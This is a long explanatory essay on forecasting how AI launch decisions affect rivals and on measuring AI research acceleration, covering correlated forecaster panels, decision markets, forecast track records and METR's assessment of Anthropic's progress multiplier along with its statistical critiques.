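Suppose individual estimates of Δ have a standard deviation of six months and ten forecasters err independently. The standard error of their average is 6/√10, or about 1.9 months. If the true effect is one month and the average is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence interval still runs from −3.3 to 5.3 months. The company would need about 280 independent forecasters to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a one-month effect from zero.

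It couldn't find 280 independent forecasters, because people who follow AI read the same scenarios, look at the same charts and talk to one another. Let σ be the standard deviation of each forecaster's error and ρ the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. To find the variance of the average, we add up all the variances and covariances and divide by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

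variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Only the part with *n* in it shrinks as the panel grows. The rest, ρσ², stays the same however many people the company asks. With σ at six months, the standard errors in months are:

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
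| 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Even if the correlation between forecasters' errors is only 0.1, averaging any number of their forecasts is no more accurate than averaging ten independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about three.

An analyst can't estimate the correlation from the panel's own answers, because a shared error moves them all together and doesn't add to the spread between them. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten answers would typically have a standard deviation of about five months, not six. An analyst who assumed independence would divide five by √10 and report a standard error of 1.6 months, less than half the true figure of 3.6. Estimating the correlation would take many resolved questions that the same people had forecast.

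A company can try to lower the correlation between forecasters' errors when it chooses the panel. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the prediction site Metaculus, reports that people who build forecasting bots get better results by combining several models, and that one builder added xAI's Grok because its errors correlated weakly with those of the others. For a panel on launches, the company could recruit some chip buyers and investors as well as the usual AI forecasters.

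Averaging best guesses also hides how unsure each person is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A company that collects only one number from each forecaster therefore misses about half of the uncertainty.

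### Learning of a delay and causing one

Forecasters can read "if the company delays" as either "if you learned that the company had delayed" or "if someone made the company delay." Their answers can differ greatly between the two readings, because a company usually has a reason for delaying, such as a safety problem or a disappointing model.

In the earlier example, the forecaster's two equally likely waits were 24 and 36 months if the company releases the model now, and 26 and 38 months if it delays release by six months. The delay adds two months in either case. Suppose the wait is short if the new model is strong and long if it is weak, and that the company delays 80 percent of weak models but only 20 percent of strong ones. If the forecaster learns of a delay, she concludes that the model is probably weak and expects to wait 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 26 = 35.6 months. If she learns of a release,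 she expects to wait 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 36 = 26.4 months. The delay causes only two months of this 9.2-month difference. The other 7.2 months arise because she infers the model's likely strength from the company's decision.

A delay can also be evidence that a model is strong. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking. Suppose companies mostly delay their strongest models, with the same percentages reversed. The forecaster then expects to wait 28.4 months for the milestone if she learns of a delay and 33.6 months if she learns of a release. Her answers seem to show that delaying brings the milestone forward by more than five months, though she still believes that it pushes the milestone back by two.

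Statisticians write P(*A* | *B*) for the probability of *A* on learning that *B* is true, and P(*A* | do(*B*)) for the probability of *A* if someone makes *B* true. A company deciding when to launch needs the second. It can ask forecasters to suppose that something unrelated to the model, such as a lottery, caused the delay, and to keep their beliefs about the model unchanged. A court order would be a worse choice because it might also frighten other developers. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of the two probabilities its forecasters estimated.

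### Decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about this problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on an outcome in several markets, one for each option, and the organiser refunds all bets on the options it doesn't choose. For a launch, traders could bet on a rival's next release date in two markets, one for if the company launches in March and one for if it launches in September. The difference in prices would be the markets' estimate of the launch date's effect.

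*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, objected that such prices are ordinary conditional probabilities. The blogger Dynomight illustrated the objection with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59 percent chance) or always lands tails (a 41 percent chance). Traders can buy contracts that pay a dollar for heads, and the organiser will flip only the coin whose contract ends up more expensive. Coin A is more likely to land heads. But if other traders may discover which way coin B lands, a contract on B is worth more, because the organiser will probably flip it if it always lands heads and refund the money if it doesn't. Prices can therefore rank the worse option first. Dynomight also argues that no payout formula can fix this as long as the organiser cancels bets on the rejected option.

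Hanson had recognised the problem early, and his slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*, list it as "decision selection bias". He thinks it is avoidable. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes a real market that Bolton Bailey ran on the coin example, in which coin B's nature was announced 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B far above A at first, but the closing prices were right. Hanson concludes that the bias arises only when traders set prices, new information arrives, and the organiser then uses that information to decide. He proposes taking prices just before the decision, making sure everyone knows when it will happen, and letting people with inside information trade.

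AI launches usually follow the sequence Hanson warns about. If forecasters answer in the autumn and the company tests the model over the winter before deciding in the spring, the decision depends on results the forecasters hadn't seen. To follow Hanson's advice, the company would have to ask again just before deciding, and either show the forecasters its test results or include staff who know them. It could share the results under a confidentiality agreement, but someone inside would still have to disclose the other reasons for the decision, such as a customer's deadline or a rumour about a competitor.

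Even perfectly informed forecasters may have little reason to answer carefully about an option the company won't take, because no outcome can contradict their forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that are correct for actions with some chance of happening from forecasts that are correct for actions with no chance of happening. If the company is certain to launch in March, a forecaster can give any answer about a September launch, including one chosen to influence the company.

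Choosing the date partly at random can restore forecasters' incentive to answer honestly. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes markets in which every option has a positive probability of selection and the organiser divides the payoff by that probability. If September has a 5 percent chance, a forecaster's score for September is multiplied by twenty when September is chosen, so on average it counts as much as if September had been certain. Forecasters then earn the most by answering honestly about both dates.

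A lottery also helps because a delay decided by chance reveals nothing about the model. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to make the decision. The organiser then uses only the forecasts that assume double ones. Double ones come up once in 36 rolls on average, so a company with four major launches a year would wait an average of nine years for the coin to decide one.

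Randomising sometimes means taking an action that the forecasts rate as worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. A company couldn't responsibly release a dangerous model at random. Hanson notes that cancelling a planned change at random does less harm than making an unplanned one, and suggests cancelling about 5 percent of them. An AI company could similarly hold back a random one in twenty of the models that had passed all safety checks. This would give clean evidence about delaying models that are ready for release, but not about delaying models the company has doubts about. It would also be slow, because each random draw yields only one noisy outcome. *Proxy Forecasting* suggests avoiding randomisation by scoring forecasters on an observable proxy for the consequences. However, it is hard to think of a proxy for what rivals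 would have done that the company could observe whichever release date it chose.

### The pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

The closest thing to a published panel on acceleration is a pilot survey from August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions. They surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, and 5 had a research background or an advanced degree in a relevant field. METR warned that the experts did not represent AI experts in general.

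The main question was about effective compute, a measure that combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would mean at least three times the earlier pace.

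The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. Most of the difference between the groups therefore seems to have come from how likely they thought such AI was, rather than what they thought it would lead to. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take people about a day, changed neither group's forecasts much, as many participants already expected such scores by 2027. Assuming a consensus among experts that AI could replace human researchers had a larger effect. The experts then thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much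 more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5 percent for all four, and the experts' were above 18 percent. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Participants' written reasons suggest this was because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this.

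METR called the results "suggestive evidence" and some of the aggregate figures fragile, because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. It also saw signs that some participants had understood the definitions differently. The small panel makes the wide disagreement a bigger problem. With eight people, a roughly 93 percent confidence interval for the median runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, which is nearly the whole range of answers.

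The outcome will also be weak evidence about which group's forecast was better. If the acceleration happens, the evidence will favour the experts' 20 percent over the superforecasters' 8 percent by 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1.

All the pilot's conditional questions were of the "if we learn" kind, which suited METR because it wanted to know how to interpret test results. Nobody asked the participants what would change if a company released a model or held it back, so the pilot contains no estimate of the effect of a deployment decision. It does show that a panel can answer carefully defined questions about acceleration, and how much eighteen well-chosen people can disagree.

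### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The record of ordinary forecasts about AI is now long enough to score. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had resolved. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper and carbon capture far more widespread than they turned out to be.

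The tournament's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but they did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of past trends.

A later group of forecasters, the 421 people who answered a survey about 2025, did better. Most were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI found that their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, RE-Bench and the mathematics test FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on a software engineering test, and 13 and 20 points too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity, respectively. They did worse on revenue, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion a year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

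Some forecasts for 2025 overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, set out a detailed path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Its staff had meanwhile pushed back their expected dates for advanced AI.

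In 2026, the errors reversed direction again. Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the result may not represent the four years of progress that the forecasts suggest.

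Forecasters missed more clearly in the spring. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, counted in human working time. At 80 percent reliability, the longest time horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median prediction for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, already close to both predictions.

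Individual specialists made the same kind of mistake. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the time horizon at 50 percent reliability would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher in case progress was speeding up. By early March she thought the forecast was clearly too low. In August she scored ten further predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, and roughly on schedule in planning events and making videos. When she made these predictions, several people whose views she respects told her they were probably too bullish.

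Forecasts of acceleration itself have been no more accurate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises its author's earlier forecast that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, and predicts that it will be decidedly faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was about 1.9 times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt's highest figure only just reaches the bottom of METR's range, though the two may not measure quite the same thing.

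Forecasters tend to share these errors, as the formula for correlated panels assumes, but the direction of the errors changes from year to year. Forecasters who responded to 2022 by expecting more progress would have overshot with *AI 2027*, and those who then slowed their forecasts by a third would have forecast 2026 poorly. Mowshowitz considers the November estimate several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. So an organiser can't correct a panel by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

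A good record on short-term questions also does not identify the people to trust on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risk. Forecasters in the survey about 2025 did best on benchmarks, where they had a series of past scores to extend, and worse on revenue, where the data were thinner. There is no past series for the effect of a launch on rivals, which is a further reason for caution.

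The size of the recent errors also shows how hard it is to make an accurate paired forecast. By May, the actual figure had nearly reached the spring panel's forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months early. Suppose that forecasts of a rival's progress after a March launch and after a September launch each had errors with a standard deviation of seven months. For the error in the difference between them to have a standard deviation of one month, the two errors would need a correlation of about 0.99. Forecasters might manage this if they treated the September case as the March case with one small change, but then their answer would be almost entirely their assumption about that change. Nobody could check the correlation either, because only one of the two outcomes can be observed.

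## Testing whether capabilities are improving faster

Benchmark scores show how fast AI has been improving, although nobody can observe what a launch changed. An analyst can divide the current pace of improvement by an earlier pace to get a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 2, an improvement that used to take two years takes one. The earlier pace has to stand in for the pace under a different deployment decision, so the multiplier also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods.

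### From benchmark scores to a progress multiplier

A single benchmark is a poor record of several years' progress. Early models fail nearly all of it, later ones pass nearly all of it, and it separates models well only in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, joins many benchmarks into one long scale. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different tests. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The expected score is

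score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the benchmark's steepness, *α*, is 0.1, a model whose ability is ten points above the difficulty scores 73 percent. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best fit all the recorded scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still get comparable abilities if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

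Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link these to Epoch's public data, so an AECI of 150 is not equivalent to an ECI of 150.

An analyst calculates a progress multiplier by plotting ability against release date, fitting one line before a chosen break date and another after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it put the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a multiplier of 1.86. Doubling every score wouldn't change the multiplier, because both slopes would double, but stretching the top of the scale would make recent progress look faster.

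### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure a company's progress multiplier is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

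METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it because the estimate is a ratio of two slopes. For example, if the later slope is 29 points a year and the earlier one is between 12 and 18, the ratio is between 1.6 and 2.4.

A confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the multiplier was 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic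 does, which would make their scores a worse measure of real progress.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but not all. The estimate is close to the 1.9 figure, but it also draws on evidence that the staff could not publish. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, so it matters to the company whether the true multiple is just below or just above that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

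METR also guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. If the multiplier were 1.3 instead of 2, AI would add only 0.24 times the old pace, and if it were 3, AI would add 1.6 times. So even if the 80 percent were exactly right, the acceleration due to AI could vary nearly sevenfold.

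The 80 percent is also the hardest of METR's figures to check. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and that METR gave little weight to their informal polls. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but that AI is probably the main reason it has stayed high. She did not take part in the project and notes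 that Anthropic redacted her METR colleagues' reasons for this conclusion.

METR said the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the evidence suggests. It also said the acceleration could be lower if factors other than AI played a larger part, if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in the earlier period, or if recent models are overfitted to benchmarks, meaning that their test scores have improved more than their ability to do other work.

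### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose when it did. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

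According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a serious concern, because a company that had learned how to double its pace would help its rivals do the same by publishing the details. The evidence that best explains an acceleration may therefore also be the most dangerous to release. But the same details are commercially valuable, which makes the concern a convenient one for Anthropic to cite, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

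Some of the process is also relevant to how far to trust METR's judgment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for most of the argument, more than METR itself thought ideal, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

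### Few models and a movable break date

Anthropic published enough of the AECI graph for outsiders to refit the lines, but the main difficulty is that the graph has so few points. In April, Anthropic calculated one version of the earlier trend from eight models and got a slope of 13.6 points a year instead of 15.5. Using that slope would have raised the April multiplier from 1.86 to 2.1 without any change in the recent scores.

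Moving the break date had a much larger effect. When Anthropic put it at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, instead of Opus 4.5, the multiplier rose from 1.86 to 4.3. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, and slopes estimated over such short periods are unreliable. If models' scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope of a line through two models released two months apart has a standard error of 2√2 ÷ (1/6), or about 17 points a year, which is more than the entire earlier slope. With nine models spread evenly over a year, the standard error is about 2 points a year. METR had a full year of scores after the break when it published, so its estimate was far more stable than the April ones.

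Anthropic and METR both knew the scores when they chose where to place the break in the trend line. Searching for a break makes it easier to find one by chance, because any series of noisy points will seem to bend somewhere. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), Donald Andrews calculated how much stricter a test must be to allow for this. In an ordinary regression with one coefficient that might change, the usual test statistic must exceed about 3.8 to be statistically significant if the break point was chosen in advance. If the analyst searched the middle 70 percent of the data for the best break, it must exceed about 8.7. The exact thresholds are different for a regression with a time trend, but the test must still be stricter after a search.

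METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a statistic of roughly 16, so its break would survive that correction if every model were independent evidence, but some models are not. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commentary on METR's graph, dprkay (2026) notes that two unreleased models, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public ones. dprkay takes them to be different checkpoints, or saved stages, of the same underlying models. They differ from their public counterparts by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If such overlaps left the data with only half the independent information that METR's interval assumes, the statistic would fall to about 8 and the break would no longer clearly pass. Half may be too pessimistic, but the overlap would not have to be implausibly large to make the break doubtful on the published scores alone.

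The multiplier also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's April calculation used only models that had set a new record. This excluded Opus 4.7, which was announced nine days after Mythos Preview and scored lower, within about a point of the old trend. A model that fell back to the old trend therefore could not lower the multiplier. One reason to use this rule is that people worried about acceleration care most about the best model, but it discards some of the evidence that would count against a general speedup.

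### A steeper line or a single jump

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, about five months of progress at the earlier pace. Perhaps Anthropic found one large improvement and then continued at that pace. A slope ratio can't distinguish this from a lasting acceleration, because a line fitted through a jump is also steeper.

Suppose capabilities rise at 15 points a year, except for a single jump of 6 points halfway through the final year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year has an extra slope of 1.5 times the jump, or 9 points a year. The total slope is then 24 points a year, which gives a multiplier of 24 ÷ 15, or 1.6, although the underlying pace never changed. If the lines fitted before and after the break date are made to meet there, the multiplier is still about 1.45. Mythos Preview arrived roughly halfway through METR's year, so that one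 model could in principle account for a good part of the 1.9 multiplier.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether capabilities jumped once or are improving faster. At 15 points a year, a milestone 60 points away takes 48 months to reach. A single jump of 6 points shortens the wait to about 43 months, whereas a pace 1.6 times as fast shortens it to 30.

According to Mowshowitz, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos from the public models alone, but the internal models rule that out. Adding the most recent internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. dprkay also thinks a jump alone doesn't fit, and allowed for both a jump and a change in slope. For the largest model family at each date, Opus and then Mythos, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. dprkay then assumed that researchers need time to make use of a new model and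 that it affects only later training runs. With a ten-week delay after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69.

These refits suggest that progress did speed up, but by a factor of less than 1.9 for much of the year. dprkay guesses that the multiplier was about 1.5 for most of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. That is a reasonable reading, but the dataset is small, and a model with a jump, two slopes and an adjustable delay can fit a dozen or so points well even if it is wrong. dprkay also mentions that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

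dprkay counted the explanations given by the researchers whom METR quotes, too. Two of the eleven mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another gave a favoured interpretation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only a note that it was a non-AI factor.

### A speedup that OpenAI may have had first

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, other developers' trends should steepen as well. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that they did, but at a different time and for a different reason. The slope of the best ECI scores across the industry roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models such as o1. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

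On this account, the break in Anthropic's trend reflects the gain from large-scale reasoning training, which came about a year late. Each company's pace of improvement has doubled once, and the best scores across the industry have not doubled their pace twice, to four times the original. In 2024, nobody credited the doubling to AI agents, because the agents weren't good enough.

The wider data fit at least the first half of this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared seven kinds of trend, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves. It found acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four measures of capability. The argument would also explain why METR's multiplier falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI's earlier doubling makes the period before October 2025 look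 faster.

METR's reply would presumably rest on evidence that outsiders can't see. Like nostalgebraist, METR thinks non-AI factors contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but they disagree about what has kept the pace high since. Cotra credits AI, arguing that a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so something must keep adding research effort to sustain it. But if nostalgebraist describes the ECI data correctly, OpenAI's slope stayed steep after 2024 without much help from AI. If so, a one-off change of method can keep progress faster for a year or more. A further steepening at Anthropic, or a second break at OpenAI, would be harder to explain this way.

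### What benchmarks leave out

METR limited its judgment to well-specified tasks because the AECI is made up of such tasks. Developers can check answers to programming or mathematics problems automatically, so they can use these problems both to test a model and to reward it during reinforcement learning. This is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to appear.

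If benchmark scores had always risen twice as fast as research ability, the progress multiplier would still be correct, because both slopes would be twice too steep and their ratio would be unchanged. But as companies devote more of their training to problems that can be checked automatically, scores may rise faster still relative to other abilities. The multiplier would then overstate how much progress in research ability has sped up.

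METR's update for the last quarter of 2026 tried to cover both checkable tasks and tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, continues METR's time-horizon series with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on checkable tasks continued along its exponential trend.

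A single low result on open-ended tasks doesn't show how fast models are improving at them, since measuring that takes results from at least two dates. But the result makes it risky to read METR's factor of 2 as a doubling in the pace of progress generally. Designing an evaluation is close to an AI researcher's everyday work, and if models are still useless at it, much of research may have sped up less than the index has.

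Indices also differ in what they cover. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not find a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's diverge. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more for AI that speeds up its own development. That is sensible for his purpose, but a multiplier from the AECI partly measures progress in coding.

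METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a benchmark with the steepness used earlier, a model 30 points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 95 percent, and a model 40 points above it scores 98 percent. That 10-point gain adds only 3 percentage points, which a few badly written questions could hide, while the same gain in the middle of the scale adds 23. As more benchmarks saturate, the index must rely on the few that are still hard, so errors in those count for more.

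This problem affected the time-horizon series early in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra reports METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over fourteen months of progress if horizons double every four months.

### Time horizons and the choice of scale

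Two reanalyses from late 2026 tested the time-horizon method. METR had treated each task's length as known exactly, although it often had only a few human attempts to base it on and sometimes had to guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

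The doubling time is so much steadier because a shared error cancels out, as it does in paired forecasts. If METR recorded every task as half its true length, every model's horizon would be halved, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length don't cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible example, which only METR has the data to test. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished faster than typical workers. That would make the hardest tasks look too short and recent progress look too slow.

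Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's time-horizon scale. METR's method assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore raised difficulty much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

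Whether progress counts as accelerating depends on the scale. If horizons double every four months, each tenfold increase takes about 13 months, and progress is steady on METR's scale. On Fithian's scale, the same models improve little in the first 13 months and a lot in the next 13, so progress speeds up. Fithian's fitted scale predicts results better, which is a reason to prefer it, but it still measures how hard METR's tasks are for AI, not how important it is to be able to do them.

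The apparent trend can also change with the required level of reliability. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the series, describes the plot at 80 percent reliability as looking like stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. Anyone who estimated a multiplier from that plot could find a speedup or a slowdown, depending on the date they chose for the break in the trend.

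### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare how well their models predict text, a measure that does not depend on benchmarks, and published OpenAI's own record. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next fragment. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both fall as predictions improve.

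OpenAI measures this loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 47 percent for the correct fragment. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits on such measures and to cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

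*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one break to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out its internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, so by this measure OpenAI's progress became 7.1 times as fast.

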